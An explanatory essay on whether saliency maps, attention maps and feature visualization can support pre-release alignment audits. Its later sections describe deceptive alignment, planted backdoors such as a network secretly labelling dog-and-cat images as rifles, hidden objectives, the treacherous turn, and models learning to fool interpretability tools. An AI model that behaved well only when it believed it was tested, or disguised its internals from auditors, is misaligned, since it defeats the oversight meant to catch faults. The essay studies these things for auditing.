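# Can Visual Explanation Tools Be Used to Audit the Alignment of Capable AI Models?

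## What visual explanation tools show and what an alignment audit asks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, automatically, so developers can have access to every weight and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. Visual explanation tools turn part of the computation into a picture that a person can inspect. Researchers developed many of these tools on image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Some researchers have since proposed using the pictures to check, before release, whether a model has learned what its makers intended.

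The tools show different things. A saliency map scores each part of one input by its influence on one output, such as how much each pixel of a photograph affected the score for "dog". An attention map shows the weights that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses to mix information from different parts of its input. Feature visualization synthesizes an image that activates a chosen piece of the network as strongly as possible, to show what that piece responds to in general rather than in one particular input. In *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna and Kamath (2026) similarly distinguish pixel-level questions about one image from feature-level questions about what a model learned in training.

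### Saliency maps

The oldest of the common recipes is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the score of class $c$ is a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of pixel values, $w_c$ is an equally long list of weights and $b_c$ is a constant. Then the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with a linear function, and the weights of that function are derivatives:

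$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$, and $k$ runs over the red, green and blue channels of that pixel. One backward pass through the network, which training also uses to adjust weights, computes all the derivatives. Bright spots are the pixels where a small change would move the score the most.

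The input gradient measures influence only in a narrow sense. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a tiny network that computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function equals $\min(x, 1)$, so it rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its slope is 0, so the input gradient gives $x$ a score of 0, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The paper reports that in real image networks, this flattening makes gradient maps pick out irrelevant pixels.

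Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the whole way from a neutral starting point to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's output, $x$ the input, and $x'$ the baseline, for instance a black image. The subscript $i$ picks out one pixel, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 as the picture fades in from baseline to input. For $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope at the point $2\alpha$ is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, so

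$$\mathrm{IG} = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

Both results are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change at $x = 2$, which is zero. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving from the baseline, 0, to 2, so its result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, the result would also be 0, because $f(1.5)$ and $f(2)$ are equal.

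The scores from Integrated Gradients always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend only on the function that the network computes, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs on every input get identical maps. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that treats interchangeable inputs alike among those that integrate gradients along a single path. It is no longer the only one if averages over several paths are allowed. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley-Shubik method, borrowed from the economics of cost sharing, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, reviews later proofs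 that single out the straight-line path and notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

Grad-CAM works at a coarser grain. A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers when the method appeared, holds in each layer a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, go to the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaning and location, and weight its maps by their effect on the class:

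$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at one grid position, $Z$ the number of positions, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores to probabilities. $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect on the score of raising map $k$ a little, and $L^c$ is the resulting heatmap, a weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and keeping them sometimes makes the heatmap cover more than the object in question. In the networks they used, the heatmap is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph. On a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM for "cat" highlights the cat, whereas some finer-grained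 gradient methods gave nearly the same map for both animals. But Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse, so it can locate the cat without showing what made it a "tiger cat" in particular.

In occlusion, the investigator covers one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. The method needs no derivatives. In an example from Krishna and Kamath, the probability of "elephant" falls from 0.95 to 0.75.

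### Attention maps

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or, in image models, small patches) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In an attention layer, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define it, the network derives three more vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ is

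$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ the key at position $j$, and $d_k$ the number of entries in each. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when query and key match. The fraction as a whole is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 over all the positions $l$ on which $i$ may draw. Three tokens with scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors: for random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the product is $d_k$, and very large products push softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

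The layer multiplies each value vector $v_j$ by its weight $a_{ij}$ and adds up the results, so the output at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked into $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. A weight of 0.67 on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the output. From the second layer on, the vector at position $j$ already contains information that earlier layers brought in from other positions, so the weight applies to more than the word at that position.

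An attention map is the grid of these weights, drawn as a heat map. The original transformer, a translation system, had 18 attention layers, each running eight attention computations ("heads") in parallel, so it produced 144 grids for a sentence and its translation. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned readability as a side benefit of the design, since many heads appeared to track the syntax and meaning of the sentence. Katanforoosh, in *What’s Going On Inside My Model?*, a Stanford lecture, presents attention maps as the transformer's equivalent of saliency maps. But an investigator computes a saliency score afterwards to explain one particular output, whereas the network itself uses attention weights to compute all its outputs, so they aren't specific to any one of them.

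### Feature visualization

The subject of a feature visualization is usually a unit, meaning a single neuron or a channel (one detector applied at every position of the image). It can also be a feature: a direction in activation space, that is, a fixed combination of many units that researchers take to stand for one concept. The picture comes from a procedure called activation maximization, which looks for

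$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $a(x)$ the activation of the chosen unit or feature, $R(x)$ a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ the strength of that penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used a class score for $a$ and the sum of squared pixel values for $R$. The search runs as follows.

1. Choose the target and start from an image of random noise.
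2. Run the image through the network with all weights frozen, and compute the derivative of the bracketed expression with respect to every pixel.
3. Add a small multiple of that derivative to the image, so that the activation rises.
4. Return to step 2. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, went round this loop 2,560 times for each picture.

Unlike training, this search changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. When the target is a class, both teams preferred to use its raw score rather than its probability, because the search can raise the probability just by making the other classes less likely.

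With no penalty, the procedure raises the activation but fills the image with fine-grained noise that resembles nothing in the world. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. They trace part of the noise to layers that shrink the image and leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Regularization counters the noise by pushing the search towards natural images. One kind penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step, but this removes real edges along with the noise. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up. The strongest kind confines the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. Those images look almost like photographs, but it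 may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

Researchers can study a unit by synthesizing an image that strongly activates it or by finding the real images in a dataset that activate it most. Synthesis helps separate what drives the unit from what merely accompanies it. If every photograph with a high activation contains both a dog and a lawn, we can't tell from the photographs alone which one matters. Real images are more varied and include weak and moderate activations, while the optimizer returns a single extreme. Olah and colleagues give an example in which each method corrected the other. A synthesized image for one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Further syntheses, forced to differ from one another, had no eyes in them and pointed to fur texture. The dataset images broadly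 agreed, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which is one reason to study directions as well as single neurons.

### What an alignment audit looks for

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers intend, and an alignment audit is a systematic search of a trained model for goals or behaviours that they did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors". An auditor does not know in advance what to look for, whereas a benchmark measures a property that somebody has already named. In the paper's test, an automated auditor receives a language model with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, without being told which, and submits ten guesses at the end.

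They also sort auditing tools by the access they need. Black-box tools, such as occlusion, use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, such as gradient maps, attention maps and feature visualizations, read or change its internals.

The AI company Anthropic already runs audits of this kind before it releases its models, and Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested its procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier audit, of the company's Claude Opus 4, and names two main difficulties: audits take researcher time, and it is hard to know whether they caught everything.

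The mildest fault an audit might catch is reliance on a spurious cue, an input pattern that predicts the right answer in training but has no real connection with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position both gave the right answer. The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes moved. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

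In a system that acts, the counterpart is a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but departs from it elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a separate replication.

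Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary failure because the agent still acts skilfully, and Langosco and colleagues build this into their definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and if, on average over its trajectories $\tau$ there, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. Here $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the behaviour under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under a mixture of policies with no goal. A proxy need not be something visible like a position. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests and learned to hoard the keys.

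Deceptive alignment is harder to test for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, for models that have their own objective and also represent the one their trainers reward. Such a model may pursue the trainers' objective only as a means of getting through training. It then behaves as intended for as long as it is being trained or observed.

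A slightly extended version of a toy maze from the same work distinguishes three faults. Every door in training is red. An image classifier that labels anything red as a door relies on a spurious cue. An agent that is rewarded for reaching doors but heads for any red object has a proxy goal, and a maze with blue doors and red furniture exposes it immediately. A deceptively aligned agent also pursues red objects, but it has a model of the training process and walks to the blue door whenever it believes the maze is a test. Changing the colours does not expose it, so the evidence would have to come from its internals or from situations it does not recognize as tests.

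A model's abilities determine which of these faults it can have. For such an audit, a capable model is a general-purpose one that plans, uses tools or works on long tasks. Katanforoosh opens with a model of this kind, a language model of 200 billion parameters that developers use to run tool-using agents, but he introduces saliency maps with an animal classifier for a zoo. The classifier can depend on a spurious cue, but it takes no actions over time, so a proxy goal would have little to affect. Hubinger and colleagues also hold that image classifiers generally do not search through options for those that best serve an objective. Deceptive alignment requires even more: an objective, a model of the training process, and behaviour that depends on both.

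## The case for auditing with visual tools

One of the most detailed early arguments for auditing models with these tools is a second-hand account. In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, first author on the paper about deceptive alignment, published a post titled *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah, a co-author of *Feature Visualization*, led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". Olah added that he owed many of the ideas to a group of researchers around *Distill*, a journal he had founded, and that not all of them would agree with him about safety.

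### A second chance before release

Olah described to Hubinger four ways interpretability could make AI safer, and put auditing first. Before releasing a model, developers use all their tools to examine what it has learned. If they find a dangerous proxy, they discard the model and train another. Olah calls this a mulligan, the golf term for replaying a bad shot. Developers could also catch problems early by regularly auditing weaker systems.

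Some simple arithmetic shows what the second shot is worth. Suppose that a training run produces a faulty model with probability $p$, that an audit catches the fault with probability $q$ and never rejects a sound model, and that developers retrain until a model passes. If the runs are independent, the chance that the released model is faulty is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, the audit cuts the risk from one in two to one in six. With $p = 0.9$ the risk is still 64 per cent, and with $p = 1$ the audit doesn't reduce it at all, because every new run reproduces the fault and the audit eventually misses it. In that case developers have to know what went wrong and change the training, so a picture of the fault is more useful to them than an alarm alone.

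In a 2021 research prompt also titled *Interpretability*, Olah argues that testing a model works for problems somebody has anticipated, and that looking inside it can help find others. Software engineers catch many unanticipated problems by reading code, and Olah wants to make networks readable in the same way. His example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions. Most work on bias in machine learning concentrates on a few categories such as race and gender, but researchers who looked inside CLIP found units for pregnancy, parental status and mental health.

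A unit that responds to pregnancy is a reason to look further, but it may not be a fault. In an 80,000 Hours interview from the same year, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said it wasn't clear that one would want to remove such units. He also didn't yet know of a compelling case in which such a discovery had led to a better model.

He defended pictures in that interview by arguing that summary numbers leave out too much. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly the same averages and spreads but look completely different when plotted. A network contains far more structure than these datasets, and someone who doesn't yet know what is in it can't tell which numbers to compute.

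In the interview, Olah also described two outcomes more ambitious than the mulligan. The best was to understand everything inside a powerful system. Failing that, researchers might understand one aspect of it, such as whether the model is being manipulative right now. The mulligan was for a world in which tools catch problems only "with some probability". Even then, he thought, finding real faults in weaker systems would help society judge how risky the stronger ones are.

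### The auditing game

The Clarity team's goal in 2019 was more ambitious than that. According to Hubinger, they wanted tools that catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky", and they measured their progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network. In the post's example, it then classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools alone and without looking at error cases.

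The ban on error cases is the main reason the test resembles a real alignment audit. An auditor who could look through the network's mistakes would soon find a few pets labelled as rifles. Without those mistakes, the auditor is like a developer whose model fails only in situations that nobody has tried.

Feature visualization suits this game much better than saliency maps do. A saliency map explains one output on one input, so the auditor would have to feed in a photograph of a dog with a cat before the map could show anything odd, and by then the auditor would already know the answer from the label "rifle". With feature visualization, the auditor could synthesize images for the rifle class without such a photograph, and might find fur and ears in them. But the network presumably still recognizes ordinary rifles, so a single synthesized image could easily show only a gun barrel.

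Olah hoped that success against an opponent who hides faults would carry over to faults that arise from training alone. In 2019 there was little evidence that it would. Hubinger reported no scores from the game, and Daniel Filan, in a later review under Hubinger's post, wanted to know how well the auditors had done.

*Automating Auditing* (2021), Hubinger's proposal for language models, develops the game further by adding a judge, who writes down how the model should behave and scores the auditor's diagnosis. The auditor cannot see the training data or the original model, but can run the altered model on test inputs. Hubinger allowed this because he wanted interpretability tools to be compared with ordinary testing, not to win because the rules banned it. He values the game because an auditor needs worst-case transparency, some understanding of everything about the model, including what it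 has not learned. Researchers who explore a network freely get what he calls best-case transparency, a very good understanding of some things about it. Olah and Hubinger both co-wrote a later study of language models with hidden objectives, which the AI Alignment Forum lists on its *AI Auditing* page.

### How readability might change with capability

Olah conjectures that, over part of the range, networks become easier to interpret as they get stronger. His curve of interpretability against model strength starts high, because a simple model such as a linear regression has one readable coefficient for each input. It dips for mid-sized networks, which, in Olah's view, lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It rises again as stronger networks form crisper concepts, until somewhere around human level. After that it falls, because the concepts stay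 crisp but become alien to people.

Olah's evidence in the post is that he finds the image classifier InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also cited work by Jacob Hilton and others in which features became more interpretable as models trained on more varied data. He thought this was perhaps the most rigorous result supporting his view, though the researchers varied the data and not the size of the model.

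Both comparisons concern the rising middle of the curve, far below general human ability. Filan found the evidence weak even there. He argued that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to ours, but that we can't reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network builds it. Feature visualization without constraints produces bizarre pictures, which suggested to him that researchers don't really know what the units represent. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to extract. For example, neuroscientists can't read people's ordinary concepts from the wiring of their brains.

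The upper end of the curve is more speculative. A commenter asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, would sit on it. Olah guessed that the program has abstractions human players lack, and hoped people could learn them with effort. He later said that image classifiers were already better than him at telling dog breeds apart. "Human level" is therefore not a single point on the axis, since a model can be past it for dogs and well short of it for everything else. Hubinger suspects that the final drop occurs only because the human reader is unaided, and that a person assisted by AI might be able to interpret more capable models. Researchers have since run experiments with human readers that bear on the curve.

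Crisp concepts would not be enough if there were too many of them to inspect. Olah thinks people could still translate a whole network into code that a human can follow, as one might recover a program's source from its compiled form. He believes this is possible even if the code is as long as the Linux kernel and the work involves inspecting every neuron.

By his own figures in the 2021 prompt, there was a long way to go:

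- Researchers had reverse engineered about 30 per cent of InceptionV1, counted by neurons, and nobody fully understood any non-trivial network.
- The largest circuit (a group of connected units that together do one job) that anyone had worked out had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models of the time had millions of times as many.
- Symmetries, such as many rotated copies of one curve detector, had simplified some circuits by a factor of up to 50.

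Olah said in the interview that having a thousand people audit networks would not be "entirely crazy" if the stakes were high enough. He rated his chances at somewhat better than even, but said he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic" and that scale worried him most. Others have since given up on the full ambition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks it is probably dead, according to third-party notes on a 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds (Part 1)*.

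Olah's optimism also doesn't extend to every tool. He contrasts his programme with work that approximates what a network does in particular cases, and he said that it is very hard even to state rigorously the question saliency maps are meant to answer. A commenter asked what it would mean for the recovered code to be faithful. Gabriel Goh, also of the Clarity team, proposed that it should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy, so researchers could delete weights that don't affect accuracy. This standard is too loose for an audit. If no test image shows a dog and a cat together, deleting the planted rifle rule doesn't change accuracy, so the code would count as faithful even though it omits the rule the auditor is looking for.

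### The condition about deception

Hubinger writes that a second chance could help a lot as long as the AI "isn't actively trying to deceive your interpretability tools", as it might under deceptive alignment. Excluding such deception leaves what he calls more standard robustness problems, such as proxy goals.

How much of the alignment problem this condition sets aside depends on whether a model that deceives its trainers can also deceive someone reading its weights. The deceptive agent in the maze fools anyone watching it, but it still has to work out that it is in a test and that it is after red objects, and it may be unable to disguise that computation. If it can't, the condition sets aside very little, and inspection can reveal deception that testing misses. If capable models do learn to disguise their internals, the condition sets aside deceptive alignment entirely.

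Experts disagree about whether audits can catch a deceptive model. Hubinger wrote in *Automating Auditing* that he was very pessimistic about detecting one after training, because he expects it to fool the checks. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that models could eventually come to hide their cognition, but that this may be extremely hard and careful observers would probably see it happening. Olah's 2021 prompt leans towards Christiano's view, since he wants auditors to catch problems such as the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well only during training. None of the three had experimental evidence from a deceptive model.

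Developers can also cause the deception themselves. Another of Olah's four uses for interpretability is to reward a model during training for reaching its answers in the right way. He and his co-authors had already warned that a model trained to look right in their interface might learn to fool them. Hubinger wants to use the tools in training anyway, to prevent deception from arising, while Olah tends to prefer keeping them as an independent check. The mulligan also creates a little of the same pressure, because retraining until a model passes favours faults the tools can't show.

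The condition is a large concession. Developers can often find the faults that remain under it by other methods. Langosco and colleagues, for example, exposed the CoinRun agent's proxy goal by moving the coin, without examining the network's internals. Tools that read internals have the fewest alternatives when a model behaves well in every test, and the condition excludes many of those cases.

### Five premises

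To extend the case for visual tools from image classifiers to the alignment of capable models, one has to accept five claims about the pictures, though neither Hubinger nor Olah presents the case as a list.

1. They are faithful. A picture changes when, and only when, the computation it describes changes.
2. They bear on goals. An auditor can tell from them what a model pursues, as well as what it responds to.
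3. They hold under deception. They stay accurate when the model, or someone who trained it, has a reason to mislead the viewer.
4. They reveal unsuspected faults. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for will still find it.
5. They stay usable as models grow. People can read the pictures of a very large model, and can get through enough of them.

Olah's comments from 2019 are relevant to the second and fifth. He granted that people could reasonably doubt whether progress on vision models would carry over to models that plan, learn by reinforcement, work with language or are very large. He also thought that agents trained by reinforcement can go wrong in many more ways than classifiers. He replied to the doubters that in 2013 nobody had expected researchers to get this far with vision models either.

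A modest audit for spurious cues needs few of these premises. The developers of the pneumonia classifier need only the first if they already suspect the metal token on the scans, and the fourth as well if nobody suspects it. The second doesn't apply to a classifier, and the third matters only if somebody has tampered with the network. The fifth has to hold only for networks up to the classifier's size. Such an audit is useful even when it is unreliable, because developers can remove every cue it finds.

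An audit for deceptive alignment needs all five premises at once. The auditor suspects that a capable model has a goal of its own and a reason to hide it, and can't tell from its good behaviour where to look. The first premise is also harder to check. The developers of the pneumonia classifier can test a saliency map by covering the token and running the network again. An auditor who suspects a hidden goal may have no comparable experiment, because the model may recognize it as a test. If the pictures show nothing wrong, that is a reason to release the model only if the tools would probably have shown a hidden goal had there been one.

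## Whether a map reflects what the model computes

Half of the first premise, that a map changes whenever the computation behind it does, is easy to test. Anyone with the weights can deliberately disrupt the computation and check whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with the common saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

### Scrambling the network

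Their first test replaced trained weights with random numbers. They started at the top layer, nearest the output, and worked down until every layer was random, drawing a new map at each stage. They also randomized single layers and left the rest intact. They tested Inception v3, which classifies the photographs in the ImageNet dataset, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

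The second test uses a new network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The network was trained until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. It can do that only by memorizing them, and on new images it does no better than chance. A map that depends on what a network has learned about digits should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

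| Method | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, object still visible | Signs change, object still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Backpropagation computes the input gradient, except that it sets negative entries to zero on the way back through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

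Integrated Gradients is harder to classify. Once the top layers are randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new scores drops to about zero, but the maps remain similar if we compare only absolute values. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird is still recognizable after several blocks of layers have been randomized. This is because every score contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which with a black baseline is just the brightness of the pixel. A black pixel therefore scores zero in any network, so the map of a white digit on a black background shows the digit even if the network can't recognize digits.

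Suppose an auditor sees the outline of a bird in a Guided Backpropagation map and concludes that the network recognizes birds by their shape. A network with random weights, which recognizes nothing, produces the same outline. The outline therefore isn't evidence for the auditor's conclusion. Adebayo and colleagues make the same point with an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network but whose output looks strikingly like some saliency maps.

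Later work has weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the result depends on the images. In an ordinary test photograph, a single object often supplies both the strongest edges and the evidence for the label, so a good map can look like an edge map. They built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so that the correct map depended on the task. Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient did the same, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these checks to prefer one method over the other.

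Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two further objections in 2023, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, channels with large activations tend to keep contributing strongly to the output even when the layers above them are random, so a faithful map should still look partly the same. Second, maps of pure noise score very well on the test because they are different each time they are generated.

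So a method that fails on one kind of image may still work on another, and a method that passes may still be wrong. Neither criticism undermines the warning against judging maps by eye. A map may mark the right object because of the photograph alone, and an auditor can check this by drawing the map again for a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the two maps look alike, the map is no evidence of what the model learned in training.

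### What complete maps cannot settle

Randomization tests show only that particular methods fail on particular networks. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved a limit for a whole family of methods. It covers every method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, or to the same difference averaged over many baselines.
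- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps.

Integrated Gradients has both. So does SHAP, a widely used relative of the Shapley-Shubik method.

A model with a single input is enough to show the difficulty. Completeness then leaves no freedom at all, because the one score has to equal $F(x) - F(x')$. Take the function $\min(x,1)$ from earlier and two others:

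$$f(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad g(x) = \max(x-1,\, 0), \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 3 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$, so every complete method gives each of them a score of 1. But at $x = 2$ the first is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling, so the score doesn't show whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise or lower the output. The same problem occurs with image models. If a model adds up a separate function of each pixel, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel the score that its function would get alone, which again doesn't show whether that function is flat, rising or falling at the input.

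A test is "no better than guessing" if its sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1, as they would for a biased coin. A perfect test would reach 2. Suppose an auditor applies a rule to the map that declares the output to be falling with probability $p$. The map is identical for $g$ and $h$, so the rule declares both functions to be falling with the same probability. Its sensitivity is therefore $p$ and its specificity is $1-p$, which sum to 1. The theorem proves the same ceiling of 1 for any rule that relies on a complete and linear method, in the worst case over a moderately rich class of models, which neural networks easily form.

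The result applies to questions that auditors ask, including whether a model relies on a spurious feature and what input change would reverse a decision. However, it does not cover several other cases.

1. A question about the total change from baseline to input. Completeness is an answer to exactly that.
2. Models from a restricted class. If $F$ is linear, dividing a score by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the slope, and the slope is the same everywhere.
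3. Methods that aren't complete. The input gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, 1 and −1 for the three functions, which separates them perfectly, though it would miss a bend just beyond that point.
4. Running the model again. Evaluating each function at 2 and at 2.1 settles the matter with no map at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the last of these, which is to decide exactly what the question is and then evaluate the model repeatedly to answer it. This is much harder for auditors with no particular cue in mind, who have the most to gain from a map, because they would have to choose among an enormous number of possible changes.

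The theorem is also about the worst case. Real networks may rarely contain functions like $h$. If so, a map could be decent evidence most of the time, but the auditor would need separate grounds for believing this.

Correlated inputs cause another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. It describes the ranking of a collinear pair as a coin flip. Neighbouring pixels are often close to collinear, and a spurious cue almost by definition tracks the real evidence in the training data. The paper's remedy is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. The average may tell a scientist something about the data, but a developer needs to check the one model being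 released, and the average could hide that this model relies on the wrong feature of the pair.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights don't necessarily explain a network's prediction, even though the network itself computes and uses them. They studied small recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving a word out. Jain and Wallace then froze each trained network and searched, text by text, for other attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. They usually found some that were very different from the originals.

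A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier reads the output of the attention layer linearly, so that word $j$ contributes $s_j$ and the prediction depends only on $\sum_j a_j s_j$. If three words contribute 2, 1 and 0, the weights $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$ both give a total of 1, though the second word has all the attention in the first map and none in the second. For a text of $n$ words, the weights must only sum to 1 and keep the total fixed, which leaves $n - 2$ independent ways to change them. A recurrent network leaves more room to change the weights, since the vector at each word already contains information from its neighbours.

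Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main technical objection was that a network computes attention weights from the input, using parameters trained together with the rest of the model, so weights swapped in by hand don't come from any trained network. A fair rival would be a complete model that makes the same predictions with different attention on every text. They trained such rivals and found this harder than swapping weights one text at a time. They also found that on some of the datasets, a network with uniform attention did about as well as the original. Attention mattered little there, so those datasets couldn't show whether it explains anything. They then moved the learned weights into a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The weights improved its performance, so they do carry information about which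 words matter.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace want the one reason for a prediction, so if a very different set of attention weights fits equally well, they count that against the original set. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can be one of several explanations for a decision, and that a plausible one is still worth having.

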